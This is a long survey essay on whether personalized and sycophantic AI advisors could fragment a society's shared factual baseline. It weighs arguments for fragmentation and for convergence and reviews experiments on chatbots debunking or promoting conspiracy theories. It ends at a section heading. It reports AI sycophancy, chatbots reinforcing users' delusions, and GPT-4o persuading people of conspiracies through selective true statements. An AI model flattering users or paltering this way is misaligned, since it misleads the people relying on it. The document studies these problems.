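# Fragmentation risks from personalized and sycophantic AI advisors

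## What personalization, sycophancy and a shared factual baseline are

An AI advisor is a language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that people consult for facts, explanations or decisions. Personalization means changing the assistant's answers based on what it has stored or inferred about the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the evidence calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A shared factual baseline is the set of factual claims, and accepted ways of checking them, that people in a society hold in common even when they disagree about values. Some researchers and commentators worry that personalized and sycophantic advisors could weaken this baseline. Others expect chatbots to draw people back toward common facts, and still others think advisors should differ from one user to the next.

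### How many people use AI advisors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it has 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The company also said that ChatGPT receives about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but did not explain how it compared the two.

In the United States, 49% of adults have used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, Guskin and Schreier (2026) reported for ABC News in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. The figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, which changed its question in 2026, so they are not strictly comparable. In Pew's report, *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, about four in ten use them to search for information and 13% get news from them.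 Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so more adults read machine-written answers than use chatbots.

Political use is much smaller. When Pew asked again in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A local news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), reports that 76% of those users looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults, and the breakdown is based on only 427 people. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports a higher figure from a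 May poll, in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but that poll measured plans, while Pew measured use.

The best source for other countries is the *Digital News Report* by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research center at Oxford. The report draws on almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year before, and 1% call AI their main source. Most of the rise came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette (2026) noted that use did not rise in the UK or the US. People at the political extremes use chatbots for news more than average (16% of the very left-wing, 15% of the very right-wing), which the institute attributes to their greater interest in news. A third of those who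 use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. This bears directly on the shared baseline because these users rely partly on the assistant to decide whom to believe.

### How developers build an assistant, and where it can adapt to a user

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting network can continue a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian one, and it has no settled manner of its own.

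Developers turn a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples or preferences. In the usual form of preference training, the model produces two or more answers to the same request and a human rater picks the best one. The developers use many such picks to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Sometimes another language model replaces the rater and grades answers against a written rubric. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, or the rubric gives such answers higher grades, the assistant learns to agree.

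This procedure doesn't fit the assistant to any one person, since every user gets the same parameters (the numbers that training sets inside the network). But an assistant that tends to agree with users gives different answers to people who believe different things, so its answers can be personalized in effect even if it stores no facts about anyone.

Fitting to a user or group, whether deliberate or not, happens in four places: the conversation, the stored profile, the system prompt and fine-tuning. In the conversation, the user does it, often without meaning to. Someone who mentions being a nurse, or complains that politicians want to take "our guns", adds a clue about themselves to the text the model uses to compute its next answer. That clue is normally lost when the chat ends, but a user profile remains. The profile is a short summary of the user, perhaps covering a job, a diet and some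 opinions, which the assistant stores and the software adds to the model's input in later conversations. It can therefore influence the answer to a question that reveals nothing about the user.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's operator puts before every conversation. Users generally do not see it. It is usually the same for all of them, so it is better suited to tailoring answers to a group than to an individual. For example, an operator can instruct the model to argue as a conservative would, or to rely only on a named list of outlets.

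The conversation, user profile and system prompt all reach the model as text, and removing the text removes the effect. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effect doesn't depend on that text. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a party or campaign group with the means can fine-tune its own copy, which the company that built the model cannot recall. The result is one kind of faction-tuned advisor, an assistant that expresses one political or ideological camp's views. A system prompt or a restricted list of sources can produce a cheaper version.

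### When agreement counts as sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a group that worked at Meta, argues that sycophancy is inappropriate agreement, meaning validation of a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction or resistance. This definition is narrower than everyday talk of "yes-man" chatbots, which treats any agreement as suspect.

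Suppose a user writes that murders in her city fell last year. If the records show a fall, an assistant that agrees gives her the answer it should give anyone. Contradicting her to seem independent would be a mistake, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call inappropriate pushback. If the records show a rise, giving her the same reply, word for word, would be sycophancy.

A measurement of sycophancy therefore first needs to establish whether the user was right. The Meta group's grader, itself a language model, gives each user claim one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags the reply only if it fails to challenge a claim that warranted correction. On 299 examples that three of the researchers had labeled by hand,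 the grader matched the majority verdict 275 times. The value-based label matters for politics because a claim such as "Abortion is wrong" is not a factual error, and an assistant does not fail by declining to dispute it.

Studies that count more kinds of agreement report higher rates, which are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots, all now long out of date, 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, but some of the statements were warnings about climate change, where agreement is easy to defend. SycEval reported sycophancy in 58% of interactions. As Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, that figure includes both "progressive" cases, in which the user was right and the model changed its answer to agree,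 and "regressive" cases, in which the model accepted the user's mistake. The Meta group's definition excludes the progressive cases.

Checking validity can also miss sycophancy, because a model that agreed with everyone would appear faultless when users happened to be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore test models on claims that are false, contested or impossible to verify, where a habit of agreeing can be detected.

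### Fragmentation, polarization and disagreement about values

Sycophancy is a fault in a single exchange, while fragmentation is a population's loss of its shared factual baseline. Fragmentation occurs when people or groups rely on different facts, or on sources the others cannot see or will not accept.

Two neighbors might disagree about lowering the speed limit on their road. Both accept the police accident record, and both accept that the lower limit would prevent about two serious injuries a year and add four minutes to the drive into town, but only one thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. This is an ordinary disagreement about values, and it could persist however good their information was. If their views harden over a year until one wants cars banned from the road and the other wants no speed limit at all, they have polarized, meaning the distance between their opinions or choices has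 grown. They still share a factual baseline, because either could cite the accident record and the other would accept it.

Fragmentation begins when one neighbor has read that a road had eleven accidents and another has read that it had three, or when one of them has come to believe that the police invent the record. This can happen even when their opinions are similar, since both might favor a lower speed limit, each for reasons the other could not check. So a finding that chatbots make opinions more or less extreme does not by itself show whether they fragment public knowledge.

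### Missing voices and distrusted voices

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways that people lose touch with facts that others hold. Its author, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, complains that public discussion confuses them. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in the New York art world but could miss his own country's slide into fascism, because even trustworthy sources can give poor coverage. Bubbles form because people tend to seek out the like-minded and because others filter what they see, as search engines do when they tailor results to each user.

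Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders clearly, but they have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community with a large gap in trust between members and non-members, where people must share a core set of beliefs to belong, including some that justify the gap. His main example, taken from the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose steady attacks on the mainstream media gave his followers a reason to dismiss its reports before hearing them.

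Bubbles and echo chambers therefore need different remedies. Showing people the evidence they are missing can get them out of a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members already expect hostile reports from outside.

The distinction also applies to AI advisors. An assistant that never brings up a study its user would dislike helps create a bubble, but a newspaper, a friend or a second assistant can still break it by mentioning the study. If an assistant teaches a whole group that universities and statistics offices lie, it is helping to build an echo chamber, and a second assistant will help little if the group has learned to distrust it too. A chatbot that merely agrees with its user is not an echo chamber in this sense, although the title of the paper by Nehring and colleagues uses the term.

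Nguyen points out that people can gain unwarranted confidence from advisors they chose for agreeing with them. If a man who believes in the Paleo diet picks advisors because they believe in it too, their agreement should hardly reassure him, but he can easily forget why he chose them and feel confirmed. An assistant whose answers follow its user's opinions offers much the same empty confirmation, and the user may not know that the answers were selected to agree.

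### Three test cases

In a simple case of personalization, an assistant remembers that a user is vegan and suggests lentil stew where it would suggest beef to someone else. This is harmless because the two users want different dinners and neither acquires a belief about the world that the other would dispute. It would stop being harmless if the assistant also personalized the facts, for example by telling the vegan that a plant diet needs no source of vitamin B12, because a vegan might like to hear it, while giving everyone else the correct information.

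Suppose two users ask the same assistant how many murders their city recorded last year. One, whose profile mentions keeping a gun for self-defense, gets 212. The other, whose profile mentions volunteering for prison reform, gets 148. If both figures cover the same year and use the same definition of murder, at least one is false. This is fragmentation. If the two users meet at a hearing on the police budget, they will have to argue about the murder count before they can discuss the budget, and each will have what looks like a decent source. Figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to the users' profiles. Police and health authorities can count killings differently, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one person asking twice may get two figures. Asking again tends to expose random errors, which affect all political camps alike, but an error that follows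 the user's politics comes back each time.

Personalized answers can leave users with conflicting beliefs even when every sentence is true, and this is hard to detect. Suppose two users ask whether their city is getting safer, after a year in which murders fell by a tenth and car thefts rose by a third. One is told only about the murders and concludes that the city is safer, while the other is told only about the thefts and concludes that it is not. Neither user would find an error by checking the answer. A grader that looks for mistaken claims would find none either, because the answers are accurate and the users asserted nothing.

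Every answer leaves things out, and Nguyen grants that filtering is not bad in itself. A woman who parks on the street has good reason to hear about the thefts first. The selection becomes a problem if the assistant chose the thefts because her profile suggests she votes for the party that campaigns on crime. The two selections can look identical from the outside, and she never sees the answer the other user got. In Nguyen's terms, she is in a bubble. It is fragile because five minutes' talk with the other user would burst it, provided that they do talk and each accepts the other's source.

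Philosophers disagree about how worrying this is. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem for knowledge and that people in them should try to get out. Several other writers have defended some of them. Experimental evidence also gives some reason to take selection seriously. In a study of political conversations summarized by Iyer, chatbots that supplied one-sided facts made users' attitudes more extreme than chatbots that supplied opposing facts did. Validation without facts made no such difference.

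## The case that tuned advisors will split public knowledge

The worry that people will each end up with their own set of facts predates chatbots. In the 1990s Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, predicted a "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble for a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase in his 2001 book *Republic.com* to describe a danger. He argued that a democracy needs people to come across material they did not choose in advance, and needs most citizens to have some experiences in common. A perfect Daily Me would not provide the unchosen material or common experiences that general-interest newspapers and broadcasters provided to some degree. For example, a reader who bought the paper for the football still had to turn past the page about the budget.

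Sunstein was mainly concerned with readers who filter the news for themselves. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that companies such as Google and Facebook were now filtering for people, often without their knowledge. In both accounts, the software only selects articles that other people have written.

In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* (2024), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu extend the idea to language models, which can write articles as well as select them. They describe companies placing a "bespoke AI" between each user and the internet to find information and repackage it for that user's tastes and background knowledge. For example, feeds already show a devoted fan of Ohio State's college football team plenty about the team, but a language model could also write him his own articles and podcasts, including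 conspiracy theories that tie a rival's coaches to a cocaine empire. His picture of the sport could eventually stop matching anyone else's, even that of other Ohio State fans. If the same happened with religion, education or politics, Bergstrom and Ogbunu argue, society would be "utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions". They expect some fracturing even if companies design the assistants purely for the user's benefit, and worse if companies design them to sell things.

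### The four premises

The argument rests on four premises, though writers who make it rarely spell them all out. Assistants adjust their answers to the person asking (tailoring). Those answers change what people believe (influence). People and groups choose advisors they find congenial (sorting). These private effects add up and damage the reasoning that people have to do together (aggregation).

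Bergstrom and Ogbunu base their account of tailoring on what developers call personalized alignment, in which a model learns a user's knowledge, values, goals and attention span and adapts to them. The argument works only if the claims, emphasis or sources of an answer change, not just its tone and length, and if these changes follow users' opinions rather than chance. Researchers can test both conditions by asking assistants the same question under different user profiles.

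An assistant can influence people only if they believe what it tells them and go on believing it after the chat ends. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) treats an assistant's output as testimony that a listener weighs by Bayes' rule. She multiplies her prior odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the testimony would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that crime in her city rose, and believes the assistant is four times as likely to report a rise if there was one. Its report moves her to even odds, or 50%. But if the assistant would have reported a rise either way, because its developers had trained it to please people who vote as she does, the true ratio is 1 and she should have stayed at 20%. So a sycophantic assistant misleads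 people only to the extent that they overrate its testimony as evidence. Pollak and colleagues suggest that a distinct persona, a memory of past chats and a warm manner could all lead users to give that testimony more weight.

People's choice of AI advisor can split public knowledge only if people with different politics choose different systems, those systems disagree about facts, and few people consult more than one. If developers then retrain each system on feedback from its own users, the systems could come to disagree more.

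Either tailoring or sorting could split a population without the other. A single product that adapts to each user could do so even if nobody ever switched assistants, and a party's fine-tuned model could do so while giving every supporter the same answer. The argument therefore has a private version, in which each person has a separate set of facts, and a factional version, in which each camp does. Each version has three premises, because both also require influence and aggregation. A reader who gave each premise in one version a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give that version about a 34% chance. The chance that at least one of the two versions is right would be higher.

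Aggregation is the hardest premise to observe. If a thousand users hold random errors about the murder count, the errors largely cancel and a public meeting can still settle on a figure near the truth. If the errors follow users' politics, they form two clusters. The premise also requires that the other sources people share, such as official statistics, local news and conversation, be too weak to correct them. Grey and Segerie (2025) place this outcome among catastrophic risks in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety. They write that sustained disinformation campaigns could "fracture shared reality and make collective decision-making impossible". They have deliberate campaigns in mind, but the four premises don't require anyone to intend the result.

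### How a chatbot differs from a feed

People have given similar warnings about social media for years, so proponents of this view need to explain what has changed. They point first to content that software writes for one person. A social media feed may show two users different posts, but other people can see those posts too, so a journalist can correct a false one and other readers can dispute it in the replies. Writing something new for each user used to be too expensive, but Bergstrom and Ogbunu observe that a language model can now write two tailored articles as easily as one article for two readers.

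The exchange is also private. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) points out that the idea of disinformation assumes a common space where people can contest a claim and check it against shared evidence. A false answer in a private chat never enters that space unless the user repeats it, so nobody else can rebut it or count how many people received something similar.

Finally, an assistant, unlike a newspaper, can respond to a reader's objection by producing another argument or dropping the claim. Pollak and colleagues compare this with the way religious groups and children build elaborate imagined worlds. That normally takes months or years of practice, because people have to imagine the other side of the conversation themselves. A chatbot supplies the other side at once, so a friend or pastor has less opportunity to step in. The researchers fear that society could break up into "innumerable dyadic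 bubbles", each consisting of one user and one assistant with their own tests of what is true.

Pollak and colleagues draw their evidence largely from psychiatry. In the clinical cases they review, chatbots endorsed and elaborated false beliefs until some users, including people with no recorded history of severe mental illness, developed delusions. They regard these cases as the visible extreme of something milder and more widespread, but case reports cannot establish how widespread it is. Some of their material also fits poorly with the idea that each user ends up isolated. People who lost contact with mainstream beliefs and worked out a private cosmology with a chatbot have often published it, found others who had done the same, and formed communities around "spiralism", with shared images such as spirals, mirrors and awakenings.

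### Filter Babel

Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, imagines an extreme form of the private version in a thought experiment about a woman called Maya. She wakes to a podcast that software made overnight from her interests. She adores a novelist who was invented for her alone, so no one else has heard of him. At lunch a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, narrated by someone who sounded like her favorite voice actor, and she doesn't ask whether it was the same film. In the evening she turns down a dinner invitation because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen. She spends an hour with an AI companion instead and feels "genuinely heard".

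Sarkar's account differs from older fears about technology and isolation in that Maya isn't lonely. She has a pleasant evening with the companion but comes away with nothing to share with another person, a condition Sarkar calls a "crowd of one".

He also thinks the loss would go deeper than facts, to what words mean. Words get much of their meaning from shared experiences, so people who have none in common may come to mean different things by the same words. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a private language, whose words refer to things only the speaker can know, is impossible. Sarkar replies that AI translators could make one appear to work. In his story, assistants rewrite every email into the style its recipient prefers, so Maya and her colleagues always seem to understand each other. Two neighbors arguing over a speed limit through such assistants might never discover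 that one believes the road had eleven accidents and the other believes it had three.

This scenario is far from current use, since very few people rely on AI as their main source of news, and Sarkar does not present it as a forecast. He also rejects the conclusion that personalization must make people worse at judging evidence. An AI tutor could show its user conflicting evidence, make her check where a claim came from and concentrate on her blind spots. Sarkar thinks such a tutor could, in principle, produce more resilient citizens than broadcasting ever did. One obstacle he sees is that the company running the tutor might also run the rest of her media, which would give it a conflict of interest. The other is that universities and public broadcasters, which could do the job instead, would have to win the trust of people who had never shared an experience with them.

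One remedy he suggests is a "shared-seed" mode, in which a generative system periodically gives many users the same item. He concedes that people can see the same thing and understand it differently. To test his main claim, he proposes pairing people who have spent a long time with different personalized media, letting an AI mediate their conversation, and checking whether they draw the same conclusions from exchanges that both consider successful.

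### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave dates for the factional version in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" tells a story of each year from 2022 to 2026, assuming that the earlier years happened as he described.

In the story, people are fine-tuning very large models for persuasion and propaganda by 2024. By 2026, internet services of every kind, from forums to email clients, suppress some ideas and promote others. The basic method is to make sure everyone hears the favored ideas often. A more advanced method uses the audience's measured reactions as a reward signal, so the system gets better at moving people away from some views and toward others.

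Kokotajlo expected a few very large bubbles instead of many small ones. Building the models takes money and expertise, so small companies rent them from a firm such as Google and accept whatever slant comes with them. A group that dislikes the slant has to build its own version of everything. In the story, Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" stack with its own social network, email client, payment processor and news aggregator. It is full of bugs, and its propaganda is years behind the best because it runs on smaller, older models. The internet ends up divided into four territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay mostly inside one and take on its opinions without noticing. American politics becomes gridlocked because politicians come from the same environment.

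Bergstrom and Ogbunu instead predict one bubble per person. Kokotajlo was considering the high cost of building a model, which favors a few big camps, while Bergstrom and Ogbunu were considering the very low cost of each additional answer. Both costs apply today, so a handful of companies could each serve millions of separate bubbles.

In early replies to readers of the essay, Kokotajlo granted that expecting a complete right-wing stack by 2024 or so was probably too bold. He also said that propaganda works mainly by choosing which facts to emphasize, and usually isn't false in a way that a nonpartisan could verify.

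Much of the forecast's technological side came true, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander counted the expected surge in AI propaganda among its few misses. Kokotajlo agreed in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). "I basically missed this," he said, though he thinks the propaganda did appear on a smaller scale than he had feared. The nearest thing to separate stacks was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, and the growth of its rival Bluesky. Kokotajlo would have claimed a success if that split had gone further, but plenty of left-wing users stayed on X. Collier pointed out that the forecast had AI driving people apart, and that Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky do exist. Kokotajlo replied that they had apparently not needed the technological push.

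His main explanation is political. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to him to be openly on the left and using moderation to steer debate. He assumed they would do the same with AI and that their opponents would leave and build their own services. Instead, the practice fell out of favor. Some companies swung toward Donald Trump, and others became more explicitly neutral. He suspects that companies now prefer to hedge between the parties. A company that wanted to train a model to shift opinions would also face a technical obstacle, since it would have to measure whether each user's opinions had shifted. He also used to say that governments and campaigns had been slower to use the technology than he feared, but he is no longer sure of this.

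Kokotajlo still has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect, which he thinks could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He has heard secondhand, from someone at OpenAI, that product teams in effect train ChatGPT to keep users and sell them upgrades. He argues that a company that wanted to influence politics would tilt its model very slightly and avoid anything as clumsy as the rants about "white genocide" from Musk's Grok. He doesn't believe that companies are doing this, partly because no whistleblower has come forward.

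Kokotajlo's failed prediction of separate camps is informative because the technology arrived roughly when he said it would. Capable models are evidently not enough to produce such camps; some company or movement also has to want a separate system and be able to attract people to it. The failed prediction is weaker evidence about tailoring and influence, which could be occurring within the mainstream products that most people still share. But if the tilt is as slight as Kokotajlo imagines, an audit of answers could easily miss it. Researchers would have to follow users' beliefs over time, and until they do, his larger estimate will be hard to confirm or refute.

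### How experts rank the risk

Specialists in AI risk take the worry seriously, though few put it first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of consensus reality", which the paper defines as highly personalized AI-generated misinformation that creates filter bubbles, undermines shared reality and weakens social cohesion and political processes.

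21.6% of the experts named this risk among the three that concerned them most over the next five years. It tied for fourth with dangerous AI capabilities, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5%.

This risk did not make the top five for severity. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate severity only for risks they knew well, and 112 claimed expertise in this one. The fifth-placed risk, false or misleading information, averaged 3.44 on a five-point scale and the highest-rated risks averaged 3.49, so the ranking depends on small differences. For each of the 24 risks, experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 5% or more, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The study's definition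 of catastrophe covers a global breakdown of truth and trust as well as more than a million deaths.

The written comments include some of the strongest statements of the aggregation premise. One expert wrote, "Without consensus reality, you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law." Another, commenting on false information, thought the added harm was limited because people already know little about many subjects and already absorb misinformation from television.

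Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and that experts in a field tend to rate extreme outcomes as more probable than skilled forecasters do. The definition also combines tailoring, false content and social damage in one item, so an expert who chose it may have been thinking mainly of fake news. The votes therefore measure concern about the outcome, and we can't tell from them which of the four premises the experts accept.

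## The case that chatbots draw people back to common facts

Other writers expect chatbots to leave people with more facts in common than social media has. Those who argued this in 2026 include the philosopher Dan Williams, the journalists Dylan Matthews and Eric Levitz, the economics blogger Noah Smith and a writer at The Argument, an American magazine. They point out that a handful of companies sell much the same general-purpose model to everybody. These models learned from largely the same text, so they tend to answer factual questions alike. Their answers are also usually closer to expert opinion than a social media feed is.

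Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into two kinds. "Diverging" media, such as the printing press and social media, expose people to more varied accounts of the world than before, and "converging" media narrow the range. His example of convergence is American network television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, all aimed at the same broad audience. He also classes language models as converging media because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

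His main example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Levitz writes in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that someone then asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, whether the video supported the claim, and Grok contradicted Musk. Matthews adds that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini answered such questions similarly.

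The advocates disagree about where people would converge. Williams expects them to move toward experts, and calls language models a "technocratising force" in a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). Smith expects them to move toward the middle. In "Save us, Digital Cronkite", an essay republished by Asia Times, he points out that a Democrat who talks politics with friends mostly hears other Democrats, while a chatbot learned from text by members of both parties, so its opinions should be nearer the national average. On a question that most people get wrong, that average could be far from expert opinion.

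A small calculation shows why a common answer could have this effect. Suppose Democrats on average think there is a 20% chance that a policy will raise rents, and Republicans think there is a 90% chance. They all ask the same assistant, which puts the chance at 60%, and move a third of the way toward its answer. Democrats end up at about 33% and Republicans at 80%, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to about 47. It would shrink just as much if the assistant had answered 5%, so agreement can grow whether or not the common answer is true. Smith accepts this and warns that getting everyone to believe the same thing is different from getting them to believe the correct thing.

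### Why the answers would be alike and mostly accurate

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* gives the fullest account of why the models resemble one another. Only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware that a leading model needs. Those companies train on overlapping text and hire from the same few thousand researchers, who move between them. Kelsey Piper, who writes for the magazine, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek the same 15 questions, and found that they expressed broadly liberal values even in languages whose speakers often don't share them. The similarity she found is in values, though, and models could share values while disagreeing about facts.

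Chatbots' training data draws more heavily on some sources than others. Google Patents, Wikipedia, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals were among the largest sources in a dataset used for Google's T5 and Meta's Llama models. Developers then train the models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. The Argument expects even the models' errors to lean toward the mainstream, like those of a Wikipedia editor working from partial memory.

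This mechanism is weaker when assistants search the web, because their answers then depend partly on the pages they find. Two assistants with the same training could give different answers because they found different pages. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) describes a Politico magazine article in which two news researchers reported that leading chatbots cite partisan websites, so that voters get "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

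Levitz also argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. They want to sell to law firms and banks, which won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. A social media company, by contrast, earns money from attention, so a popular video about a flat Earth is worth more to it than a dull lecture on astrophysics. An AI company could try to build a model that is careful when used for work but flattering in personal use, but Levitz thinks it is hard to add a little irrationality or political bias without spoiling the product.

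The last mechanism is patient correction in private. Williams and Levitz argue that a chatbot can answer a person's doubts for as long as that person likes without getting tired or condescending, which human experts often can't or won't do. Levitz also thinks people find it easier to back down in front of a machine, since they lose no status and nobody else is watching.

Later research supports only part of this. Thomas Costello, a psychologist who studies such conversations, told Nautilus that he had often heard people attribute the chatbot's success to its neutrality. He and his colleagues tested that explanation, and the results did not support it. The ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, cites further studies in which the facts in a chatbot's replies accounted for most of the effect, which persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. So the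 chatbot's advantage seems to be that it has the relevant facts to hand and is always available.

All four mechanisms also depend on what people would otherwise have read. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, limits his version of the prediction to people who use a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed. The Argument's figures suggest that chatbots are replacing other sources too. In one study it cites, AI summaries in search results cut clicks to outside websites by 38%, and some of those sites would have been newspapers or encyclopedias. Someone who reads a summary of a good newspaper instead of the newspaper itself gains little accuracy, though she may end up with the same summary as her neighbor.

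*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a paper by political scientists, doubts that the change will be large in either direction. It expects that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it transforms opinion. The low rates of chatbot use during the 2026 midterms are consistent with that view.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

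Much of the hope that chatbots can draw people back to common facts comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers gave these answers to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to talk the person out of the theory. The participant and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

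Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed fell by an average of 21% in the first study, compared with 1% in the control group, and by 19% in the second, compared with 3%. The effect in the first study had not faded two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly. Most participants still held on to their theory, though, and only 27% of those in the first study had dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale after the conversation.

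A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control program, and their belief did not fall significantly. This is consistent with the model moving people toward the truth and not just toward doubt, but such cases made up only about 1% of the sample.

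The experiment also complicates the worry that tailoring divides people, because the tailored conversations moved them toward a common conclusion. The model gave each believer a different argument, based on that person's reasons for the belief. The researchers think earlier debunking attempts failed partly because they used the same text for everyone.

People who trusted AI and public institutions more also changed their minds more, which fits Nguyen's account of echo chambers. But even participants with minimal trust in AI typically shifted their views by about 10 points.

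The experiment can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to take part and told the model to debunk their beliefs. Someone at home might never raise the subject, or might ask for the best evidence that the moon landing was faked. Costello and his coauthors doubted that many committed believers would seek out such a conversation. They also left open whether a model could argue as effectively for a false claim as for a true one.

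### Talking people into them

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to each choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued either against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking").

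In the first of three experiments, the team removed OpenAI's safeguards from GPT-4o. Debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points on the 100-point scale and bunking raised it by 13.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The safeguards made almost no difference, since with the standard version of GPT-4o debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points and bunking raised it by 11.9.

Compared with the debunking group, participants misled by the model (the bunking group) rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more. This is evidence against the expectation that users will notice when an advisor is one-sided and go elsewhere. However, very large changes of mind favored the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of the bunking group.

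In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.8. In about 15% of bunking conversations, the model failed to advocate for the conspiracy, and sometimes it started out arguing for the theory but turned against it as it brought in the facts. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it could still mislead people by selecting true statements and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. Its claims were about as accurate as those of the debunking model (90 and 91 out of 100), so checking them one by one would not have exposed the problem. The same difficulty arose with the two users, one of whom heard only about murders and the other only about car thefts.

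The damage was reversible, at least immediately. After each bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, participants' belief ended about six points lower than it started. Outside a laboratory, someone would have to know that a correction was needed.

These experiments used a single model. OpenAI has since replaced it with newer models, which may refuse more often. The experiments also recruited undecided people, whereas the 2024 participants were believers, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But the results still weaken the optimistic case, because GPT-4o moved people toward the truth or away from it depending on its instructions, and truth had a clear advantage on average only when the researchers asked for it. The convergence argument therefore depends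 mainly on what the companies choose to build.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X

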